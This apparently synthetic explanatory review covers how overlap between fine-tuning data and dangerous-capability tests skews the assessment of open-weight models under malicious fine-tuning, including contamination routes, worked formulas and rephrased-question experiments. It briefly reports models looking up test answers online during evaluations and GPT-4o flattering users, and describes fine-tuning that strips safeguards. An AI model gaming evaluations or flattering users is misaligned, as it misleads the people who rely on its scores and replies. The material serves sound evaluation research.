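# Overlap between fine-tuning data and dangerous-capability tests of open-weight AI models

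## Fine-tuning tests of open-weight models, and how test material gets into the training data

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights), so that anyone can run it and train it further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Before releasing a model, a developer may play the role of an attacker by fine-tuning it on biology or hacking material, then measure how much dangerous skill it has. The developer measures this with a dangerous-capability test, which is a set of questions or tasks meant to show how far a model could help with serious harm. These tests usually use harmless stand-ins, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

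A model trained on the test questions, or on similar material, may score higher than its skill warrants, and the developer may then overestimate the danger. An assessor who removes everything related to the test from the training data risks underestimating it, because a real attacker would be willing to train on that material.

### Why the test comes after hostile training

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers reported that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year, because it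 cannot remove copies from other people's machines. The model had over three million monthly downloads when the paper was written.

Safeguards inside the model do not last either. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models circulate in versions fine-tuned to disable these safeguards, and that even the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when outsiders attack them. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of such defences, assumes an attacker who controls the data, the training objective and the number of updates, and who wants the model to comply with harmful requests while remaining competent. The released version's refusal rate is weak evidence of what such an attacker could get the model to do.

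Open-weight models have also become more capable at dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. Yet developers rarely test models with hostile fine-tuning before release, or at least rarely report it. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model tested this way, gpt-oss.

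### The steps of an assessment

Most public information about the procedure comes from that one case. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the procedure malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It is a strong form of elicitation, which means any effort to get a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools or training.

The assessor first decides what kind of attacker to assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The assessor then collects training data on the subject from public question sets, in-house question sets and synthetic material, such as protocols from the internet into which another model has inserted errors for the model being trained to find. Test material most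 easily gets into the training data at this step, because public question sets and tests on the same subject often draw on the same small body of expert writing.

The next step is training, part of which rewards the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse, and part for solving tasks in the relevant field, often with access to a web browser or command line. The assessor then scores the trained model, ideally on a held-out set, whose items are not used in training or in any choice made during training.

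A raw percentage means little alone, so the assessor compares it with human experts' scores on the same questions, other models' scores, or a threshold fixed in advance. For one biology test, OpenAI had 12 experts with doctorates answer the questions and used the 80th-percentile score as an indicative threshold.

The last step is the decision. In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI framed the question as whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, a level in the company's risk policy. For biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing, and METR (2025), an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. The scores were one of several inputs to the decision, and Wallace and colleagues list threat models and available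 safeguards among the others.

### Seven routes from the test to the score

A test might have 100 questions on bread-making, written from a bakers' handbook. One question is what a baker should change when dough has not risen after two hours at 4 °C. The answer is the temperature. The table shows what could help a model answer that question besides general knowledge of baking.

| Route | What happens | Invented example |
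|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A training item repeats a test item word for word, apart from formatting. | The training data include the dough question and its answer, copied from a website. |
| Paraphrase | A training item asks the same question in other words. | "My dough is still flat after two hours in the fridge. What should I do differently?" |
| Semantic duplicate | A training item has a different wording, and perhaps a different setting, but learning to solve it suffices to solve the test item. | A pizza cook leaves dough in an unheated garage in January and wonders how to rescue it. |
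| Source overlap | The model trains on the documents behind the questions, without the questions. | The training data include the handbook's chapter on proving. |
| Other items of the same benchmark | The model trains on some of the test's questions and the assessor scores it on the rest. | The training data include fifty of the other questions, on salt, kneading and ovens. |
| Repeated use of the test | The assessor chooses training settings by their score on the test. | The assessor trains twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on the 100 questions. |
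| Looking up answers | The model finds the answer while it is taking the test. | With a web browser, the model finds a forum where an apprentice has posted the question and its solution. |

The definitions of exact and semantic duplicates come from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). Under the paper's functional definition, a close paraphrase is also a semantic duplicate. The table separates close paraphrases from other semantic duplicates because filters can find them more easily. Software that looks for shared strings of words may still catch a light rewording, but it cannot match a fridge with a garage in January.

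A model trained on some items of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can learn the habits of the people who wrote them, even though those items don't reveal the answers to the rest. If the fault in the bread test is always a wrong time or a wrong temperature, a model that has seen fifty questions can guess well on the other fifty without knowing much about dough. Shallow generalization is a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues report it for some of the benchmarks they tried.

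Using the test repeatedly can inflate a score even when the training data contain no test material. Suppose each of the twenty bread models would get 45% right in the long run. On 100 questions, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of the twenty would score about 54% if their errors were independent. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the real effect would be smaller. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a task whose correct labels are coin flips. No legitimate method can consistently beat 50% on it, so a score that stays above 50% on the visible labels comes from fitting those labels, and the gain disappears on a hidden set.

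Models are known to look up answers during tests, though the measured effects so far are modest. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched old test logs and found models that had gone online for walkthroughs of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the solver must find a hidden string. On Cybench, a public set of these challenges, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that looking up answers inflated scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. The share of answers available online varies a great deal with a test's age. For one older set of medical exam questions, their agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter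 on the web. Allowing models to browse is fair because attackers can browse too, but attackers will not find a posted answer key to their own problem.

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort the routes of contamination by the remedy that each one defeats. They conclude that keeping the questions secret stops only the leak of the questions themselves, reworded or not. The training data still contains the handbook and may contain thousands of problems built to the same pattern. A model with access to the test machine may also find the solutions in a file that someone forgot to delete.

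### How much a leak adds

Contamination occurs when training data includes test items, or material that gives away their answers, so that the score no longer measures performance on new items. Its effect depends on the contaminated share of the test items (*c*), the model's accuracy on the clean items (*a*), and its accuracy on the contaminated items (*m*).

observed score = (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × *m*

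In an invented example, *c* is 20%, *a* is 45% and *m* is 85%. The clean items contribute 0.8 × 45 = 36 points and the contaminated ones 0.2 × 85 = 17, for a score of 53%. If the developer treats 50% as the sign of dangerous capability, this model exceeds that threshold, although it would score only 45% on fresh questions of the same difficulty.

The inflation is the observed score minus *a*, which equals *c* × (*m* − *a*), or 8 points here. By the same formula, the model would reach the threshold if (50 − 45) / (85 − 45), or 12.5%, of the items leaked. On a 52-question test, the size of one of OpenAI's biology tests, seven leaked questions would be enough.

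*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) measures harm by this difference between the whole-test score and the clean-item score, which it calls "estimated performance gain". This measure counts the whole gap as an effect of the leak, which is right only if the leaked questions are no easier than the others. But a question may have spread widely because it is elementary.

*m* also does not always exceed *a*. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a complete leak of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into the training data. The model did better on GSM8K after the developers removed the leaked material, apparently because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. The formula can also err in the other direction and understate the damage when shallow generalization inflates *a* by raising scores on the supposedly clean items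 as well.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately leaked benchmarks into training data. One copy of a small open model was trained on 15,000 clean samples, and another on 10,000 clean samples plus three full repetitions of six benchmarks. The first averaged 42.5% accuracy on those benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.3%. That 10.8-point gain would be enough to change the outcome of many threshold decisions. The second model still missed almost half of the test items even though all of them were in its training data, so the 85% in the worked example is on the high side for a model of that kind.

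Overlap between the fine-tuning data and the test can only be found with a separate check, because it can't be detected from the training run. The training error falls and the test score rises, as they would if the model were really learning. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes this point about fine-tuning in general.

### Two errors, and why a threshold is unforgiving

If an assessment overstates a model's capability, the developer may withhold a useful model or spend months on unnecessary protections. An assessment can also understate what an attacker could achieve, because the assessor discarded useful training material, stopped training early or supplied poor tools. The developer may then publish weights that nobody can withdraw. Wallace and colleagues concede that their own scores may be too low, since their training data were fairly small and patchy and their tools were simple.

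One assessment can contain both errors. Suppose the model that scored 45% on clean questions could have reached 60% with the better data a determined attacker would gather. The leaky test gives 53%, which overstates the ability of the model the assessor tested but understates what the attacker could achieve. An assessor can't tell from that score alone which error is larger.

When a buyer compares products, much of the inflation in scores would cancel out. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 public models twice, once on the original questions of four well-known benchmarks and once on reworded versions. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997). The models are several generations old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. If every model has been exposed to a test to about the same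 degree, all the scores rise together and the buyer still picks the right one. In their simulation, a ranking changed noticeably only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions.

If overlap raises a model's scores, a fixed threshold does not rise with them. Comparing the model with human experts or other models is hardly safer, because malicious fine-tuning is deliberately applied to only one side. The human experts have not practised on the test, and in the gpt-oss assessment the rival open-weight models received no malicious fine-tuning, so any overlap between the field data and the test would have raised only the gpt-oss scores. Xiao and Cheng also tested one-sided contamination by ranking deliberately contaminated models among public ones. The model trained most heavily on leaked GSM8K questions dropped 17 places when they scored it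 on the reworded set.

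## Two views on what to leave out of the training data

An assessor needs an exclusion rule, which states what to remove from the training data because it is too close to the test. One view is that the rule should be strict, so that the model has not seen any of the test questions before the test, while another is that the assessor should train the model on whatever an attacker could collect. Most assessors combine the two by training the model heavily on the subject but leaving out the scored questions. They differ mainly on how much of the surrounding material to remove as well.

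METR's guidelines for testing AI agents (2024) combine the two views. Evaluators improve the model on a development set of tasks, by training it or giving it better tools, and then score it on a separate test set. If the model fails a test task for a reason that a little training would fix, such as an ethical refusal, they may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as a success. They are not allowed to train on solutions to the tasks. METR called these guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet used them to run a full evaluation. Wallace and colleagues divided their hacking challenges in a similar way, training on easier and ungraded ones and keeping the professional-level ones for the final score.

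### The case for strict separation

No developer can test a model on every task an attacker might give it, so developers have to use a test score to estimate how well it would do on the rest. Suppose the 100 bread questions are a fair sample of bread problems, and the model was not trained on them or on similar questions. A score of 45% then puts its accuracy on new bread problems between about 35% and 55%, and a longer test would narrow the range. That calculation fails for a model trained on the test questions or similar ones, because nobody knows how much of the score comes from the overlap.

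Spiesberger and colleagues want language-model testing to meet this standard, with a strict separation that outsiders can verify on open training data. They write, "True hold-out has never been tried." According to *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on training models to work at a command line, it becomes hard to tell a gain in capability from memorization when training tasks repeat or closely paraphrase test problems. That confusion could keep a harmless model from being released.

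Comparisons between models also become less reliable, even when no test question leaks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied developers who use knowledge of a test's type of task when training a model. They do not consider this malpractice, but argue that one model family may look better than another only because it was trained more heavily for the task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a large effect of this kind in mathematics. Fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model beat the original by about 27 points on average, but the gap almost vanished once every model had practised on the benchmark. A few fine-tuned models kept a lead, notably one trained on the output of a stronger model, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning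 is real.

Tests also take a lot of work to replace. For TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists with doctorates wrote up more than 100 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. They wrote three questions for each protocol, and 52 protocols remained after a quality check. If a developer trains a model on those questions, it needs new ones to test that model. METR warns evaluators that they may have to write replacements when a model has memorized several tasks. Scoring models on a test repeatedly during tuning also makes the test less informative, though more slowly than training on it does. This is one reason why *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of testing practice, recommends keeping tuning separate from testing.

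### The case for training on whatever an attacker could collect

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the opposing argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. They argue that an assessor should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors whose money, data and computing power are comparable to the model developer's. A release reaches all four groups at once, and the most capable group can also remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download, so the assessor can't assume that most misusers will be amateurs.

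Other bodies take the same starting point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious actors can fine-tune such a model to perform better at harmful tasks. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers and includes fine-tuning among its examples.

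These documents focus more on the strength of the attack than on the choice of data, but their threat model also affects what data to include. An attacker has no reason to remove a useful question set because someone else uses it as a benchmark. Public benchmarks and the papers they are based on are ordinary study material, and many are free to download. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who can collect data on the harmful subject, and their own biology training included material from four public benchmarks. METR had urged OpenAI to add training data closer to one of the tests. Casper and colleagues, however, consider it unclear whether obtaining data is a real bottleneck for attackers. The training itself is not a great obstacle, since even an attack that takes thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

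A model may score low after weak training because it lacks the skill or because the assessor failed to elicit it. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulation, lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind any capability test and concludes that many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified. It proposes that regulators halt development when a developer cannot justify them. Wang and Heckel showed that a skill can stay hidden. On a test of clinical diagnosis, they found that base models (models without later training for particular tasks) scored poorly at first but about as well as doctors after training on the benchmark. An assessor who had excluded everything resembling the test from the training data might have seen only the poor score.

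### What an attacker may train on, and what the score then means

Even if an attacker could train on this material, the score on this test may not measure the attacker's capability.

Take the bread test again, and suppose the assessor trains the model on the bakers' handbook. Say the model solves 85% of the problems that its training material covers and 45% of the others. The handbook covers every test question, because the questions came from it, so the model scores 85%. But a real bakery has problems that the handbook never mentions. If the handbook covers only 30% of them, the model solves

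0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 45 = 57%.

The training helped the bakery by 12 points, but the test shows a gain of 40 points. If the assessor had trained on the 100 test questions instead, the test would still show 85%, but the bakery's figure would stay near 45%.

So the fact that an attacker can buy the handbook isn't enough to show that the test score is fair. The score is fair if the training material covers the attacker's own problems about as fully as it covers the test. A broad textbook might do this, so the score could be fair even though the textbook helped. An answer key would make the score unfair because it covers only the test.

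A good reply in favor of broad training is that an attacker will prepare for a particular project, so an assessor who trains a model on material close to the test may be imitating an attacker who trains one on material close to the target. The analogy works if attackers can find material as close to their own tasks as the assessor's material is to the test. That seems more plausible for known biological threats, which have a scientific literature, than for breaking into a system whose flaws nobody has described. It is also more plausible when the test questions are directly about the harmful project, because a model that has learned the answers has learned some of what the attacker wants to know. OpenAI's Gryphon Free Response, which covers the stages of creating a biological threat, is one such test.

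Spiesberger and colleagues consider a related objection to their project, that a model that generalizes only shallowly may still be useful in practice because its developers can train it on all the common tasks. They accept this, but ask developers who rely on this argument to disclose that they have departed from the usual assumptions of testing. They also doubt that interpolating between known examples is always as good as handling new ones.

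Strict separation can also remove more data than the argument for it requires. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a study of how to mix fine-tuning data, distinguishes training on related tasks from leaking test items, since a model can train on a related task without seeing any test question. Its audit of about six million examples for leaked items found possible matches for about a fifth of the items on one mathematics benchmark, but did not count matching wording as proven contamination without a further check. An assessor who deleted every related task, rather than only leaked items, would lose far more data, including much that an attacker would use and that gives away no answers.

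### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is dangerous. Let *R* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *W* the cost of withholding a harmless one. Withholding is the better choice when the expected harm from release is larger than the expected loss from withholding:

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

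If releasing a dangerous model is as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer should withhold the model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is twenty times as bad, the developer should withhold the model when the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/21, or just under 5%.

The main reason to think *R* is larger is that nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas a developer who withholds a model by mistake can test it again later. Withholding a model by mistake still denies people the benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues list several, including safety research that needs access to a model's internals, private use on local machines, and defensive security work that doesn't depend on a few providers.

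*R* also depends on what attackers already have. If an equally capable model is cheap and available, one more adds little risk, though Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could make open models dangerous without any one release looking like the cause. *W* is smaller when the developer has an option between publishing the weights and withholding the model. Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. With staged access like this, a false alarm may delay the release by months without eliminating its whole value.

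Releasing a dangerous model does more harm than withholding a safe one, which justifies withholding a model on a fairly small probability of danger. But it is a poor reason to prefer an inflated score, because the developer can be just as cautious by lowering the threshold, and other people can then see the size of the safety margin. Tse and colleagues recommend this approach, with lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Suppose a developer lowers its threshold from 50% to 40% as a safety margin, and overlap adds 8 points to the score. The real margin is then 18 points, of which the developer chose only 10.

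### When an inflated score is still useful

A cautious assessor may nevertheless accept some inflation in scores. If overlap can only raise a score, a model that stays below the threshold with overlap would also stay below it without. This reasoning would apply to gpt-oss on protocol debugging. The model remained below the human expert baseline even after Wallace and colleagues trained it on protocols with deliberately inserted errors. If some of that training gave away test answers, the model's true skill was further below the baseline.

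The upper bound becomes less useful as the overlap grows. The table applies the formula from the previous section to four invented models, each of which answers 85% of the contaminated questions correctly.

| Score on clean questions | 20% of test contaminated | 50% contaminated | Whole test contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 47.5% | 85% |
| 30% | 41% | 57.5% | 85% |
| 45% | 53% | 65% | 85% |
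| 60% | 65% | 72.5% | 85% |

With a threshold of 50%, the first three models are harmless. When a fifth of the test is contaminated, the developer can still clear two of them. When half is contaminated, it can clear only the weakest, and when the whole test is contaminated, it can clear none, because the score no longer depends on skill. The developer can learn almost nothing from a high score on a heavily contaminated test, so it can get an answer from that kind of test only by keeping the test strictly separate from the training data.

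Even a low score shows only that the assessor's model has limited skill, and an attacker may train a better one. A simulated attack therefore proves only that an attacker could do at least as well as the assessor did, although Tse and colleagues describe such attacks as giving tighter upper bounds than ordinary tests. The result is close to an upper bound when the assessor tried as hard as an attacker would and had equally good data.

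The assumption that overlap only raises scores can also be wrong. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on heavily altered versions of logic puzzles, its accuracy on the originals fell from about 37% to 28%. Outsiders also need to know the threshold to check whether a score is safely below it. OpenAI told METR that it had set its biology thresholds in advance, but did not share them.

### Where the views part

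Both sides can accept that attackers use whatever they find and that a test is unreliable if its answers have leaked. Four questions remain, and the answers may differ between biology and hacking.

If training on data close to one benchmark also raises scores on other tests of the same skill, an attacker would benefit from that training too, and the high score is a fair warning. The warning is largely false if the gain is limited to the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues mostly found such limited gains, with a clear exception in programming.

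Source overlap is harder to judge, because training on the papers behind a test can teach the model the subject and also give it the test's answers. The case for strict separation is strongest when the model can answer a question by recalling one passage. If it has to reason from several passages, removing the papers mainly deprives the model of knowledge that an attacker could give it.

Setting a sensible exclusion rule requires some idea of how much exclusion lowers the model's real ability. If the loss is only a point or two, a strict rule is a reasonable way to avoid a false alarm, but with a loss of fifteen points, the developer may release a dangerous model because its test score looked safe. Wang and Heckel give a reason to take the larger figure seriously. They fine-tuned a small mathematics model on about 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on one benchmark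 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. However, they compared sources of data and did not measure the effect of removing the material closest to a test.

The last disagreement is over whether a clean second test can show that a gain is real. This control benchmark tests the same skill with questions from other sources. If the model improves on both tests, overlap with the first one can't explain the whole gain. If the second score stays flat, the gain on the first may not reflect more skill, or the second test may be too hard or require a different skill. Spiesberger and colleagues had this problem with one of their controls, on which the model scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. They call their flat results only weak evidence that gains do not transfer, and they recommend choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

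## Do gains from reworded test questions carry beyond the test?

Early research on reworded test questions measured how much training on them raises scores and whether filters catch them. Later experiments added unseen questions and control benchmarks, which are needed to tell whether a gain extends beyond the leaked questions.

### Training on a reworded test

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model such as GPT-4 to reword the questions of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects; HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems; and GSM8K, the school mathematics set mentioned earlier. A program checked each reworded question for n-gram overlap with the original, meaning a shared run of a given number of consecutive words. If it found any, the language model reworded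 the question again. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two open-weight models from Meta, on the reworded tests and scored the models on the originals.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |
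| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |

Before the training, the larger CodeLlama model solved barely half as many HumanEval problems as GPT-4, which scored 67.0%, but it scored higher than GPT-4 afterward. Training on a Chinese version of MMLU, answer options included, also worked, bringing the larger Llama model to 80.9%. Training on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C helped much less, raising the larger CodeLlama model only to 48.2%.

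Yang and colleagues put a reworded version of every test question in the training data. Their scores show that a model can learn the answer to a question from a reworded version of it. But a model that had learned only those answers could have scored the same.

They also compared ways of finding the reworded items. On 200 pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects, half of them rewordings and half random, a search for ten shared words in a row found none of the rewordings, but the rewording procedure had already discarded versions that such a search would catch. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, found most English rewordings. This method needs a similarity cut-off, however, and one that suited abstract algebra missed rewordings in sociology. The most reliable method used embeddings to pick the closest training items and GPT-4 to judge whether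 each was a rewording. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every rewording and raises no false alarms, was at least 0.94 on every comparison.

With this method, Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 18.9% of the HumanEval problems in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, and of 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a fine-tuning set generated by an OpenAI model. For MMLU, the figure in two general fine-tuning sets was only 0.5%. The CodeAlpaca result suggests a risk in fine-tuning on synthetic data, since a model that generates new exercises may reproduce test questions without anyone intending it.

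Some GSM8K training problems differ from test problems only in the names and numbers. Yang and colleagues called it an open question whether to count these as contamination.

### Semantic duplicates in a real training set

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's published training data for semantic duplicates, a broader category than rewordings. They covered all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

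To search the training data, Spiesberger and colleagues first computed embeddings for every piece of text, which took about two days on eight high-end processors. They then ranked the training items by similarity to each test item. From the closest 0.1% in each of five datasets, they took either the top 100 or a random 100. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check whether each of these training items posed the same task as the test item, posed a broader task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. They rechecked the accepted pairs with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

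To measure the first judge's errors, they labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge missed at most 4% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the test problem was only a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces (competition programming problems) and 16.5% for MBPP (short Python problems for beginners). It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Checking only the closest match to each problem would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

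Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge misses some duplicates and they checked only the closest matches. This is convincing for the number of duplicate pairs, but less so for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, since each problem had up to 500 candidates and a single false alarm would be enough to count it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 500 unrelated candidates would produce 25 false alarms in the first round, so the share depends on the second check to remove them. This hardly matters for MBPP, because about 40 of every 100 sampled candidates were duplicates. False alarms could affect the CodeForces share more, because it had only 1,150 confirmed pairs, or about two and a half per problem, though the judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample.

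Most of the duplicates don't look like copies. Spiesberger and colleagues classified 2,350 pairs and found that 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements but the same algorithm. Some of the others were broader versions of the test problem. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its duplicate, the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem is a case of the second.

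They then rebuilt the filters several developers have described in their model releases, added some standard alternatives, and ran them all on the confirmed pairs.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50 shared characters in a row | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13 shared words in a row | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
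| All seven filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The best single filter removed about one in fifteen duplicates from the CodeForces pairs and almost none from the MBPP pairs. The same filters would probably remove a larger share from raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered this data and presumably removed some of the easy matches. But the model trains on whatever the filters miss, which here was nearly all of the pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases, and only the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a filter based on meaning, without giving details.

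### Training on half a benchmark

Even if duplicates are common, they may do little harm. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark. The three benchmarks were 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark; ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues; and MBPP. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from.

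They made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the logical outline of each mystery and sometimes changed details that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they shuffled the clues, replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes, or paraphrased the text. For MBPP, they wrote five paraphrases of each task and five different Python solutions. Ranges in the table cover several kinds of semantic duplicate.

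| Training material | Before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.3–50.7% |
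| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points both on mysteries it had trained on and on mysteries it had not, so memorized answers cannot explain the gain. The worked solutions in the training data may explain much of it. After training on exact duplicates of the test questions, Olmo 3 scored 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions and 82.5% when GPT-4.1 mini did. Opus itself scores 91.6% on the test, and GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0%. Olmo 3 ended up a few points below its teacher in both cases, which suggests that it was learning how the teacher reasons about this kind of mystery.

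It is unclear whether that way of reasoning helps with other mysteries, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, both before and after fine-tuning. The MuSR experiment is therefore strong evidence that a gain can extend to the unseen half of the test, but only weak evidence that it doesn't extend to other tests.

ZebraLogic gives weaker evidence on both points. Only exact duplicates helped, by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's original training data already contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, word for word. Although the Olmo team has since fixed this, the model in the experiment had probably been trained on many of the supposedly unseen puzzles. This probably inflated its starting score, which would leave less room for duplicates to help. ARC-Challenge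 is also a weak control here because it tests science questions, so scores on it would probably stay flat even if the model had become better at logic.

The gain on MBPP carried over to another test, HumanEval. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 9 points on the seen half of MBPP, 7 on the unseen half, and 12 on HumanEval. Training on exact duplicates raised scores by 17 points on the seen half but only 2 on the unseen half, which looks like ordinary memorization. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the semantic duplicates were rich training material, with several commented solutions to every task, and forced the model to generalize. HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so the skill did not have to transfer far. Still, an attacker could use this kind of gain, and an assessor would have been wrong to dismiss it as contamination.

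The MBPP figures are noisy. Before any training, the model scored about 6 points higher on the unseen half than on the seen half, but the table compares both halves with the overall score of 46.4%. Comparing each half with its own starting score would shrink the gain from semantic duplicates on the unseen half to roughly 4 points, about the standard error for so few problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's own data that were most similar to the benchmark items. The model's score on MuSR went from 66.0% to between 65.3% and 68.6%, and its score on MBPP rose from 46.4% to 48.8%. They conclude that sharing a topic with the benchmark is not enough to inflate a score. If this holds for dangerous-capability tests, an exclusion rule could remove duplicates and keep other material on the same subject.

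The MBPP comparison supports that conclusion better than the MuSR one. Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like MuSR's murder mysteries. The closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. So the MuSR comparison shows that distantly related text did not help, but it doesn't show whether detective puzzles by another author would have helped.

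### Contamination at a natural rate

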